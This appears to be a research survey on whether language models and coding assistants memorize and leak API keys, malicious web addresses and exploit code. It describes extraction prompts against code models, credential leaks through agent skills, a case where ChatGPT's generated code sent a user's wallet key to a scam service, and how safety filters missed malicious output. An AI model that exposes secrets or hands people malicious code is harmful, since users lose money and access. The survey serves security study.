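A common control is a training sentence with one word changed. Nik Khah made such controls from sentences in six classic novels, replacing a word with a near-synonym and checking that the new sentence did not occur in the data. In more than 90% of pairs, the original was more probable than the edited version, by a factor of about 1.5 per token. The gap was about the same for sentences that occurred once and sentences that occurred a hundred times. Memorization should grow with repetition, so the originals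 were probably more likely because the novelist had chosen the better word, not because the models had memorized them.

Nik Khah also tested twelve famous lines against two sets of controls, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen famous line scores better than a randomly chosen control (0.5 is chance level). The probability was 0.83 when the controls were edited versions of the famous lines and 0.94 when they were newly written prose in a different style. The model and the famous lines were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the choice of controls.

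Twelve lines are a small sample, and the sentences in the study were only 10 to 16 words long. The results show that a modest difference in probability between training text and a loosely matched control is weak evidence of recall, but they do not cast doubt on long exact matches.

### Can a model complete text it has never seen?

Some researchers have questioned whether even long exact matches prove that a text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing text and retraining. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could complete exactly from the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 such sequences.

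Next, they deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When they instead deleted every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the first part of this experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, using a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. They selected 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorized and replaced all the training passages that contained an exact copy. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of the sequences, according to the main text (the appendix gives the share only as above 60%).

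Cooper and colleagues argue that we can still infer memorization from a match despite these results, because near-duplicates of the deleted sequences remained in the data. A model that has seen a slightly different copy of a passage has still seen its content, so completing the passage is still recall.

The evidence supports this reply for most of the surviving sequences. Liu and colleagues searched their training data for a few of them, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of each. Many of the sequences in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment were software licences and other boilerplate. Their search removed only exact copies, so it would have missed a copyright notice with a different year or name.

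Most of the roughly 1% that survived the strict filter were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue such patterns without memorizing them, but it would continue matched controls just as well, so the comparison would not count them as memorized. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model completes a text that is neither a simple pattern nor a reconstruction of similar text.

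Researchers also fine-tuned models on data built from a chosen text and designed to share no long run of tokens with it. Some of the models could then complete the text. But the data still carried the text's content, and building it required having the text.

Liu and colleagues are right that a search for exact copies cannot show that a text was absent from the training data, but their experiments do not show that a model can produce a long, unpredictable string that was absent in every form. Cooper and colleagues' reply has a weakness too, because it depends on how similar two texts must be to count as near-duplicates. If testers widen that definition whenever a model completes something unexpected, no result could count against them. The matched comparison avoids this problem by fixing the permitted difference in advance. Checking that difference still requires a search of the training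 data, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial models.

### Keys, boilerplate and exploit code

Cooper and colleagues tested encyclopedia entries and books, not keys or malware, so applying their framework to hazardous strings is an inference.

The usual minimum of 50 tokens guards against matches that are just predictable language, so a shorter match can be convincing if the string is random. A model is so unlikely to guess a random 32-character key that, once a tester has ruled out copying, memorization is the only plausible explanation for a correct match.

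Good controls for random keys are also easy to make. A tester can generate new keys in the same format and score them after the same prefix. The OpenAI experiments ranked their planted codes in a similar way. Completely new keys are better controls than copies of the old key with one character changed, because an altered copy would still share most of its tokens with the memorized string.

Short codes need more care because a model that guesses four-digit codes at random has about a 10% chance of hitting the right one at least once in a thousand attempts. For a password that a person chose, the controls should be other human-chosen passwords, not random strings.

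Web and email addresses also contain predictable parts. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that models began to recall during continued fine-tuning. When the researchers removed texts with matching names or similar fragments from the latest batch of data and repeated that stage of training, the models recalled only 10 of the addresses. Because a model's recall of an address can depend on text that contains only part of it, a suitable control for a fraudulent address would be an unseen address made of equally common words.

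Licence text is long but predictable, and the right controls depend on the question. Suppose a model completes the licence at the top of a particular file. To find out whether it memorized that file, a tester could use newer files with the same licence as controls. The model would probably complete those too, so the match would not be evidence that it memorized the file. The newer files can't be used to test whether the model memorized the licence itself, because it has already seen the licence text elsewhere.

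Exploit code raises the same problem because programs that attack the same kind of flaw often share standard steps, which a model can reproduce from general knowledge of how such programs work. Suitable controls would be programs of the same type, language and length that appeared after the model's training data ended. Ordinary harmless code lacks the shared steps, so using it as a control could set the threshold too low. New malware often reuses old code, so a tester would have to remove the reused passages from the controls or risk setting the threshold too high.

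The strongest evidence that a model is reciting a particular program is a match in details the task does not require, such as an author's odd variable names, comments or spelling mistakes. A match only in the standard steps is not evidence of recitation, though the code may work as well as the original.

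## Do code models and coding assistants give out real secrets?

Code models and coding assistants sometimes reproduce keys that occur in public code. But most of the key-like strings they write match nothing public, and testers have rarely checked whether the matching ones work. In a 2023–24 test of six tools, two keys worked, and both were examples from a payment company's documentation. Nearly all the measured rates come from models that newer ones have replaced.

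### Four grades of secret

A key that a model prints can be live, revoked or a placeholder, and all three can be evidence of recall. The model can also invent a key that no service ever issued.

Testers have three ways to tell real secrets from invented keys and placeholders. Checking the format is the weakest, because invented keys often have the right format too. Searching the training data or GitHub for the exact string is much better, since an invented key would almost never match. But a match could still be a placeholder, and the search misses keys whose owners have since deleted them.

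Trying to log in with a key shows whether it is live, but a failed login doesn't show whether the key was revoked or invented. Logging in with a stranger's key is also the harm this research is meant to prevent, so most of the researchers only searched for the keys and didn't test them.

### Open models

Open models give the clearest evidence of recall because testers can search their training data. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, 2023) studied CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-weight model that writes Python. They had it produce 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens without giving it any code to continue. They counted a snippet as memorized if at least six lines matched the training data exactly, including comments and spacing.

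The outputs contained 40,125 different memorized snippets, most of them harmless. Of 381 snippets sampled at random, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, which load other software.

Yang and colleagues then scanned the outputs for three kinds of sensitive data and kept the items that also occurred in the training data. They found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses (which identify computers on a network) and 25 keys, or about one key for every 800 outputs. They do not report how many of the 40,125 snippets contained any of these items.

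Some of the 25 may not be secrets. The scan looked for "hash keys", and the researchers do not report testing whether any of them worked. The paper prints one memorized private key, with its characters masked, as an example of a key that might expose financial accounts. The code around it is an automated test for Bitcoin software. Developers normally use throwaway keys in such tests, so this one probably never protected any money.

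The researchers also tested two larger models already in practical use, StarCoder and Meta's InCoder. They ranked 20,000 outputs from each by how likely they were to be memorized and searched GitHub for each model's top 100. They found matching code for 75 of StarCoder's outputs and 81 of InCoder's. These counts are a poor guide to typical outputs because the ranking picked the most suspicious ones. One StarCoder output matched a public file except for an email address, probably because StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses before training. The output reproduced the file's cryptocurrency addresses unchanged, but such an address only lets people send money to its owner.

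Few people use a model without giving it a task, as Yang and colleagues did. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) distinguishes two more realistic situations. In unintentional disclosure, a model shows sensitive data to a user who wasn't looking for it. In malicious disclosure, someone who already knows part of a training file gets the model to fill in the rest.

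The researchers tested two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each trained on a different version of the Dolma dataset. They counted email addresses, US phone numbers and strings that match GitHub's patterns for API keys as sensitive data. They checked a sample of the matches by eye but did not test whether any key worked.

The test for unintentional disclosure gave the models 7,973 ordinary programming and mathematics tasks and checked the answers for any sensitive string from the training code. The test for malicious disclosure used 9,711 prompts made from training files with the sensitive string removed, and counted only the correct missing string as a disclosure. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of ten attempts disclosed a sensitive string.

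| | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-v1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0.54% | 0.1% |
| Prompts from training files | about 1.9% | 2.41% |

With a single attempt, the rates were at most 0.05% for ordinary tasks and 0.63% for prompts from training files.

None of the ordinary tasks produced a secret key. All the disclosures were email addresses or phone numbers, and some of the phone numbers may have been something else, since any 11-digit number starting with 1 qualified. The breakdown by type of data covers 2,897 tasks. If one task in a thousand produced a key, a test of that size would still find none about one time in 18. Rabin and colleagues point out that even very low rates matter for a product that handles millions of prompts, and this test is too small to rule out such rates for keys.

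The models disclosed keys to a tester who had the surrounding file. The researchers tried six ways of asking, and one produced nearly all the keys, with 19 from the older release (0.95% of attempted cases) and 21 from the newer one (3.54%). Testing with only the other five would have suggested that the models recalled almost no keys.

The newer release had the higher rate even though its training data had 65% fewer code snippets with keys in them. Rabin and colleagues tested each release on the keys in its own training data, so the two rates are for different sets of keys. The keys that remained in the newer dataset may have been easier to memorize, for example because they occurred more often. The numbers are also small, and the researchers treat them as a guide for further research.

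Nie, Xu and colleagues found in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) that the token probabilities a model gives real keys differ statistically from those it gives invented ones. They counted a key as real if a service accepted it or it appeared on GitHub.

### The model behind GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a developer types, originally ran on Codex, a model from OpenAI. *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) queried Codex directly through OpenAI's interface. Its results therefore apply to the model and not the finished product, although later papers sometimes describe the study as a test of Copilot.

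Researchers sent Codex 512 prompts covering 19 kinds of personal information, from names and medical records to passwords, and collected five outputs for each. Of the 2,560 outputs, they kept the 1,443 that a statistical test classed as likely to come from the training data. They then searched GitHub for these and kept the 124 that had between one and 100 matches. Two of the researchers read those 124 and confirmed 43 leaks.

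That is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 8% of prompts. The same leaks make up 1.7% of outputs. They include all kinds of private information, and only four of the 43 were in the category that Niu and colleagues call secret. Two of those four were in the group for passwords, PINs and tokens, one was a private key, and one was biometric login data. The 125 prompts aimed at the secret category gave 625 outputs, so its leak rate was 0.64% of outputs.

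Fifteen of the other leaks were dates of birth. A date is much easier to match by chance than a key, so these are weaker evidence of memorization.

The search limits could have excluded some leaks. An output with no matches may have come from a file that its owner had since deleted. The upper limit removed strings found in many projects, which are often placeholders but can also be real keys that people copied.

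The researchers did not use any of the leaked details to log in. One of the passwords they print, partly masked, has the format of a hash, a scrambled version that a website stores instead of the password. Someone who has a hash normally can't log in with it unless they can work out the original password.

### Copilot, CodeWhisperer and four other tools

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) came closer to what users see by testing Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer as plug-ins in an ordinary code editor. It also tested two open code models and two chatbots. The researchers chose 18 kinds of secret and collected 50 public files from GitHub for each. They removed all the secrets they could detect from these 900 files and asked each tool to fill in the first missing one. Removing the others kept the tools from copying them.

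They counted a string as well formed if it had the right format, looked random and did not look like an example. They then searched GitHub for each well-formed string.

| Tool | Suggestions | Well formed | Found on GitHub | Same key as the one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 103 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 11 |
| Code Llama 13B | 194 | 100 | 24 | 11 |
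| Stable Code 3B | 70 | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 551 | 445 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 353 | 96 | 4 | 3 |

GitHub's search found about 7% of the 2,702 credentials from Copilot in public code. Most of the rest were probably invented, although the search covers only the current main version of each project and would miss a key that survives only in an older version. The share found was 14% for CodeWhisperer and 2% for Gemini.

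Copilot's total is also high because it offered up to ten suggestions per file, while CodeWhisperer offered one, so the raw counts do not show that Copilot leaks twenty times as much.

In 103 cases, Copilot filled in the same key the researchers had removed. This is strong evidence of memorization, but it adds little risk while the file is still public. In the other 97 cases, Copilot supplied a different key that occurs elsewhere on GitHub. Those cases could be more serious because the key may belong to a stranger, but the keys could also be widely copied examples.

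The researchers tried to log in with only three of the 18 kinds of secret. All three were test keys for online payment services, which developers use to try out payments without moving real money. Two keys worked, both for the payment company Stripe. Five of the six tools produced one of them, and four produced the other. Both were placeholders from Stripe's own documentation and exposed no customer.

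It is unknown how many of the other keys were live. Some of the keys found on GitHub may well have worked, since many owners leave leaked keys active for years.

Most of the recall depended on having the right file. When the researchers wrote 90 short pieces of code themselves, Copilot produced eight keys that occurred on GitHub, Code Llama produced one, and the other four tools produced none. This test is closer to what an attacker would face without knowing where a key came from, though it is much smaller than the test with 900 files.

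Results also varied by type of secret. About 82% of Copilot's suggestions for one payment company's test keys were well formed, compared with less than 1% for Amazon cloud keys, so an average over 18 types is a poor estimate for any particular one.

### Tests of newer models

Huang, Li and colleagues tested Copilot and CodeWhisperer in July 2023 and the other four tools in early 2024. Newer models have replaced all six, as well as Codex, CodeParrot and the two OLMo releases.

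Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tested more recent systems in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (September 2026). They recovered credentials from three deployed systems (GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B) and found public matches for them on GitHub. They print the credentials in masked form.

This suggests that the problem did not end with the models of 2023. But the paper shows only six of these credentials and does not report the number of attempts, so there is no rate to compare with the earlier tests. Any of the keys could be live, revoked or a placeholder, because the researchers did not try them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models than the ones tested.

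The older rates are a poor guide to how often a current assistant gives out secrets. Larger models tend to memorize more, but cleaner training data and output filters can reduce what users see. The net effect is unknown without a new test.

### Secrets that an assistant reads while it works

An assistant can also copy a secret from its context, which is all the text the model receives while it works, including open files, program output and search results.

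Copying a key from a prompt and recalling one from training need different remedies. Removing a key from a file or search index keeps it out of later prompts, but does not remove a copy that a model has already memorized.

Users often supply the secrets themselves. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot about code. Software flagged 209 conversations that might contain secrets, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged that 111 contained real ones. In 84 of the 111, the user had provided the secret. Those 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys, because some users sent the same key repeatedly. Some of the keys found were still in use.

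If such a chatbot repeats a user's key in its answer, it is copying the key from the conversation. The other 27 conversations could be more relevant to recall, but a realistic key that the user did not provide may be invented, and we can't tell from its appearance whether it was.

The risk grows with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs. Users can extend an agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that other people publish. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a marketplace. They screened the sample with software, ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment and had three reviewers classify the results.

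The researchers found that 520 skills, or 3.1%, leaked credentials. Of these, 437 did so because of careless programming, and the other 83 were malicious. The most common mistake was a leftover debugging message. A developer has a script print a key to check that it works, and the agent's software passes everything the script prints into the model's context. Someone can then get the key by asking the agent for it. Such messages made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that the researchers classed as vulnerabilities rather than attacks.

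In these leaks, the model only has to repeat text already in its context. They cannot be recall of training data, because Chen and colleagues ran the skills with fake credentials they had set up for the test.

Leaks like these can still lead to memorization later. In 107 skills, a developer had hard-coded a credential in the published files, where a crawler could collect it for a future training set. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases after the researchers reported them, but credentials removed from the original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

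A model can also leak information about a secret in its prompt without printing the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers put a secret code in the prompt and told the model to keep it private. They then trained a separate program to guess the code from the model's other output. The program did better than chance with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6, but not with Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano. The codes were only two digits long, so the result does not show that anyone could reconstruct a full API key this way.

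### The private repositories in Microsoft Copilot

In early 2025, several news outlets reported that Copilot could reveal the contents of GitHub repositories that their owners had made private. The product was Microsoft Copilot, a general chat assistant, not the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Readers of these reports could easily think that a model had memorized the code.

Lasso (2025), the Israeli security company that discovered the problem, describes a different cause in the headline of its press release, which says the repositories were exposed "via Bing Cache". Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved copies of the pages while they were public, and Copilot could still retrieve those copies after the owners restricted access. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reports the same explanation from Lasso's co-founder Ophir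 Dror, whose company had found one of its own repositories in Copilot. Copilot therefore exposed the repositories through search, not by recalling memorized text.

Lasso reports, in a research post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that it extracted 20,580 repositories through Bing's cache. The repositories affected 16,290 organisations and contained more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. These figures cover what Lasso found in the cache, not Copilot's output to ordinary users.

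Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft, which called the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. Because the repositories had once been public, crawlers may also have collected some of them as training data. A model trained on them could have memorized a key, but Lasso's findings are not evidence that any model did.

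## Do models reproduce malware, exploit code and malicious web addresses?

Language models sometimes write code that contains malicious web addresses, and one large study has measured how often this happens under test conditions. It is unclear how much of this is recall, because a model can also copy an address from the request or guess it from the name of a service. There appears to be no published measurement of verbatim recall for malware source code or published exploits.

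### The 2024 wallet theft

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, which the victim had published. The trader wanted a script to buy a token. ChatGPT's first script was for the wrong blockchain, and its second was general-purpose and harmless. The trader then required the script to buy through Pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform. Pump.fun had no official API for trading, and ChatGPT wrote code that used a fraudulent service instead.

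The code sent that service the private key to the trader's wallet. Anyone with this key controls the wallet, and legitimate services don't ask for it because users can approve transactions on their own computers. The trader spent several rounds debugging the script with ChatGPT before it ran, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes.

The fraudsters had prepared for such requests by spreading documentation for their service on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, which developers use and trust. The documentation's wording closely matched what someone trying to trade on Pump.fun would ask for. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the theft, GitHub quickly removed the fraudulent repository after the victim reported it. But in August 2025 Chen and colleagues found the service still online at a slightly different address.

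ChatGPT probably found the malicious address through a web search, although Chen and colleagues present the theft as an example of a model reproducing malicious training data. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. The article also reports that the fraudsters had registered the domain only two months before the theft. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ends in October 2023, so if one of those models wrote the code, it could not have memorized the address.

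### How often models write malicious addresses

To find out whether the theft was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues took two public lists of scam sites and collected the 28,570 pages they could still open. They used three language models to generate about 265,000 coding requests related to the text of these pages. They then gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, none of which had web search. They counted a program as malicious if at least one of three detection services flagged an address in it.

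On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

The requests read like a developer's, but all came from the content of scam sites. Chen and colleagues describe the topics in their conference slides as sensitive ones that scammers often exploit. Most programming tasks don't involve these topics, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower than 4.24%.

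The researchers also built a harder test from the 3,150 requests for which all four models had written a malicious address. They took all 1,159 requests that did not already contain a known scam address and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Reviewers then removed 182 requests that did not call for code, which left 1,377. About half concern cryptocurrency, and many of the rest involve online shops, investments or collecting data from websites.

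The researchers gave this benchmark to seven models released in 2025:

| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Malicious, share of completed programs | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
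| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

The benchmark contains only requests on which four models had already failed, about half a percent of the original set, so these rates do not mean that the 2025 models were worse than the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues call the results stress-test rates and warn against reading them as rates for ordinary use.

A retest of GPT-4o shows how much the selection matters. The researchers included only requests that GPT-4o had failed on in September 2025, so its initial failure rate on the 1,377 requests was 100%. In November, it was 50%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some decline was likely anyway, because failures that happened partly by chance may not happen again.

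Refusals explain much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, it wrote a malicious address 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Recall, copying or guessing?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models absorbed scam sites from their training data. The developers have not published that data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained a particular address. Copying and guessing could also produce many of these results.

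The benchmark has 342 requests that contain a known scam address, which a model could copy. But most of the models wrote malicious addresses slightly more often for the other 1,035 requests. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, did so for 42.7% of the requests that contained a known scam address and 48.8% of those that did not.

A request can also contain a scam address that is missing from the original lists. The paper's worked example asks for a script that uses a Bitcoin mixing service whose name is a web domain, slightly different from the listed domain that led to the request. All four original models wrote addresses on the domain in the request, but the rest of the address varied. Grok Code Fast 1's program includes a comment that marks the address as an assumption the user should verify.

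A model can guess a plausible web address from a brand name alone, even for a service it has never encountered, because many companies use their own name as their domain. All seven sample benchmark requests in the slides name a particular service or site. If a fraudster owns the guessed domain, the program is dangerous, but the model has not recalled anything.

Chen and colleagues' main evidence for recall is agreement between the models. All four original models wrote addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains, which the researchers attribute to overlapping web data. However, the models also received the same requests, so they could have copied the same domain or guessed it from the same name. They agreed much less on full addresses, with only 1,119 common to all four and 4,713 written by GPT-4o alone. We would expect this if the models often took the domain from the request and made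 up the rest.

The study also found scam sites that were not on the original lists. For the requests without a known scam address, the seven newer models wrote 7,134 different malicious addresses, of which 4,451 were new. The maintainers of one list, run by the wallet company MetaMask, confirmed 62 of the domains the researchers reported during the project. Chen and colleagues infer that these sites had probably been online for more than a year, because the original models' training data ended by August 2024. That assumes the models learned the addresses in training, but a fraudster could also have later registered a domain that matched an address a model had made up.

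Results from Google's Gemma 3 models weakly suggest that recall is not the whole explanation. The malicious rate was 34.9% for the model with 4 billion weights, 41.6% for the 12-billion model and 41.2% for the 27-billion model. Larger models usually memorize more, so the largest should have had the highest rate if recall were the main cause. The researchers think the smallest model's rate may be lower because it writes shorter programs with fewer addresses.

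The models probably memorized some of the addresses, since fraudsters copy their documentation to many sites and repetition makes memorization more likely, but Chen and colleagues do not show how many. A matched comparison with scam services that appeared only after a model's training data ended would help separate recall from guessing, but the study does not report one.

### Can filters catch malicious addresses?

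Common safety filters missed most of the malicious programs in Chen and colleagues' tests. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails flagged at most 0.7% of the malicious programs from any one model. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. These filters classify text by its content, and code that calls a scam service can look just like code that calls a legitimate one.

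Web search helped more. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, its malicious rate on the benchmark fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing about the address and the model used it anyway, or the results did not clearly identify the site as a scam.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against blocklists before the user sees the code. They knew of no deployed model that did this. Their experiment cannot show how well such a check would work, because the researchers used detection services to decide which addresses were malicious, so a check with those same services would have caught every one. In practice, blocklists miss new scam sites until someone reports them. Another service had already flagged the 62 domains before MetaMask added them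 to its list, so checking several lists would help.

### Test signatures and the garak scanner

Some well-known tests of whether models output malware signatures use harmless strings that security developers have agreed on so that people can test a scanner without handling a real virus. The best known is the EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* describes it as a 68-character program that prints a short message and contains no virus code. Antivirus programs treat it as a virus by agreement. GTUBE, described in Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE*, is a similar string for spam filters, and GTphish is one for phishing filters.

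Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) introduced *garak*, an open-source scanner that sends test prompts to a language model and automatically checks the responses. It has a test for each of the three strings. According to its documentation, a system that outputs one of these strings without a warning is probably not screening its output for dangerous content. The tests are off by default, and the EICAR test applies only to systems that are supposed to scan for viruses.

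*garak*, a page from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), describes the EICAR test as a check for "leakage" of the string and classes it as an information leak. That description is misleading, because the string is public and harmless. The detector in garak records a hit whenever the string appears in the response, whether the model recalled it, copied it from the prompt or found it through a search tool.

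If a tester ruled out the prompt and search as sources, an exact copy of the EICAR antivirus test string would be good evidence of recall, since its irregular characters are practically impossible to guess. But antivirus companies and users have been copying this string for decades, so recalling it would be weak evidence that the model can reproduce an actual virus. If the string doesn't appear in the output, that result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have refused or a filter may have removed the string.

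A hit does not always mean that a virus scanner is missing, either. EICAR's definition requires a scanner to recognise the string only if it comes at the very start of a file, followed by nothing but a little blank space. A working scanner could therefore let through a chatbot's answer that begins with an explanatory sentence. GTUBE is less strict, because spam filters should recognise it in the body of a message.

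The garak scanner also includes requests for malware, which, according to its documentation, test whether a system will write malicious code. These tests do not compare the code with known malware, so a hit could be either recalled or newly written code. Garak has separate tests for whether a model will replay its training data.

### Malware source code and exploits

No published study appears to have measured how often a model reproduces known malware or exploits from its training data. Lin and colleagues planted random keys in Gemini Nano, although their paper's title mentions "long malicious sequences".

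Malware does get into training data. Besides the 59,442 files removed from StarCoder2's data, a detection tool on Hugging Face flagged 654 files in an earlier version of The Stack as unsafe. *StarCoder* reports that the developers removed these files with help from their community before releasing version 1.2. Such removals make recall harder to test, because a model could have learned the removed programs only from copies that the scanners missed.

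Huang and colleagues found that verbatim memorization usually requires repetition, so a model is much more likely to memorize a leaked virus copied into hundreds of repositories than a program that appears once. But the number of public copies is an unreliable guide to how often the same text appeared in a model's training data, because developers often remove duplicates before training and malware authors change their code to avoid detection.

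The recall rate for typical code seems to be low. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a model trained on a set of functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) with a reference model. It counted a function as memorized only if the trained model reproduced it nearly verbatim and the reference model did not. By this measure, the trained model had memorized 0.5% of the functions. For OLMo 3 7B, a smaller model trained on the same data, the rate was up to 50% lower, depending on the dataset. The 47% that Al-Kaswan and colleagues extracted from CodeGen came from preselected passages. Neither study sampled malware, so neither figure is an estimate for malware.

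Deployed chatbots can also reproduce long passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 different training examples from the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT for about $200. The longest had over 4,000 characters, enough for a script of about 100 lines. But the recovered code was mostly short fragments, often JavaScript, that occur repeatedly online. The paper does not report recovering a complete malicious program.

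Long programs are difficult for a model to reproduce exactly. If a model gives every token of a 2,000-token program a probability of 0.999, sampling produces an exact copy about once in seven attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about once in 500 million attempts. However, an attacker would not need an exact copy, and short exploits are easier to reproduce than large malicious programs.

Many exploits contain a block of encoded instructions for the target computer that has to be exact, because one wrong character can make it useless. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models recalled blocks of stored values more readily than program logic, so a model might recall such a block even if it got the surrounding code wrong. But nobody seems to have tested this with exploits.

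A chatbot's willingness to write a known virus doesn't show whether it has memorized the code. It may refuse despite having memorized it, or comply by writing something new. Whether a recited program would help an attacker more than a newly written one is a separate question.

Researchers could test this directly on an open model such as StarCoder2, which Salerno and colleagues chose for their study of ordinary code partly because its training data are public. They could search the data for malicious programs that the virus scan missed, test how well the model completes them, and compare the results with those for similar programs written after the data were collected. StarCoder2 is also a code-completion model without a chatbot's safety training, so refusals would be less likely to hide what it had memorized. The researchers could publish the recall rates without the programs.

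## How does reciting code differ from being able to write it?

A model that prints a working program may have memorized it, know how to write programs of that kind, or both. In a test of models from 2026, some reproduced large parts of public software projects from memory, while another solved nearly as many of the same tasks with code that hardly overlapped with the originals. Blocking copied code would therefore do little to limit what a model like the latter can build.

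### Recall, adaptation and new solutions

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of dates. In exact recall, the model outputs a function from its training data word for word. In adaptation, it starts from a function it remembers and changes what the code does, for example by making it accept another date format. Code with only the variables renamed still counts as a near-verbatim copy. In a new solution, the model uses what it knows about the programming language, without following any particular program it has seen.

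Adapted code and new solutions are both evidence that a model can write code rather than just recite it, since neither is a copy. They are hard to tell apart because even good programmers build new software largely from familiar pieces. A match with a short program is weak evidence of recall because there are only a few sensible ways to write a simple function.

Passing a coding test doesn't show whether a model recited memorized code or wrote its own. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. Researchers usually study contamination because it inflates scores, but it also provides evidence about which code models remember.

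### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized the solution to a task that appeared after its training data ended. If it does much better on older tasks, it may be recalling some of the solutions.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on 1,055 dated programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model showed a sign of contamination at its own cutoff date (p = 0.023 and 0.017, respectively) but not at the other cutoffs tested. If later problems were simply harder, the sign would not line up with each model's own cutoff.

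*InteractBench* (2026) tested six newer model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on another set of contest problems and found no sudden drop in performance by problem date. This is weak evidence against memorization because each point on its curves averages all problems from a given year onwards, so an advantage on older problems could show up as a gradual decline.

For security work, the most informative comparison is in *CyberGym*. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. An AI agent received a description of a flaw and the project's code, and had to show that the flaw was real. The researchers split the results by whether the flaw became public before or after each model's cutoff:

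| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. But the samples are too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Even the drop of about 40% in GPT-4.1's success rate after its cutoff could be due to chance. Two other security benchmarks, Cybench and *CVE-Bench* (2025), have only 40 tasks each, so splitting them by date would reveal only a very large difference.

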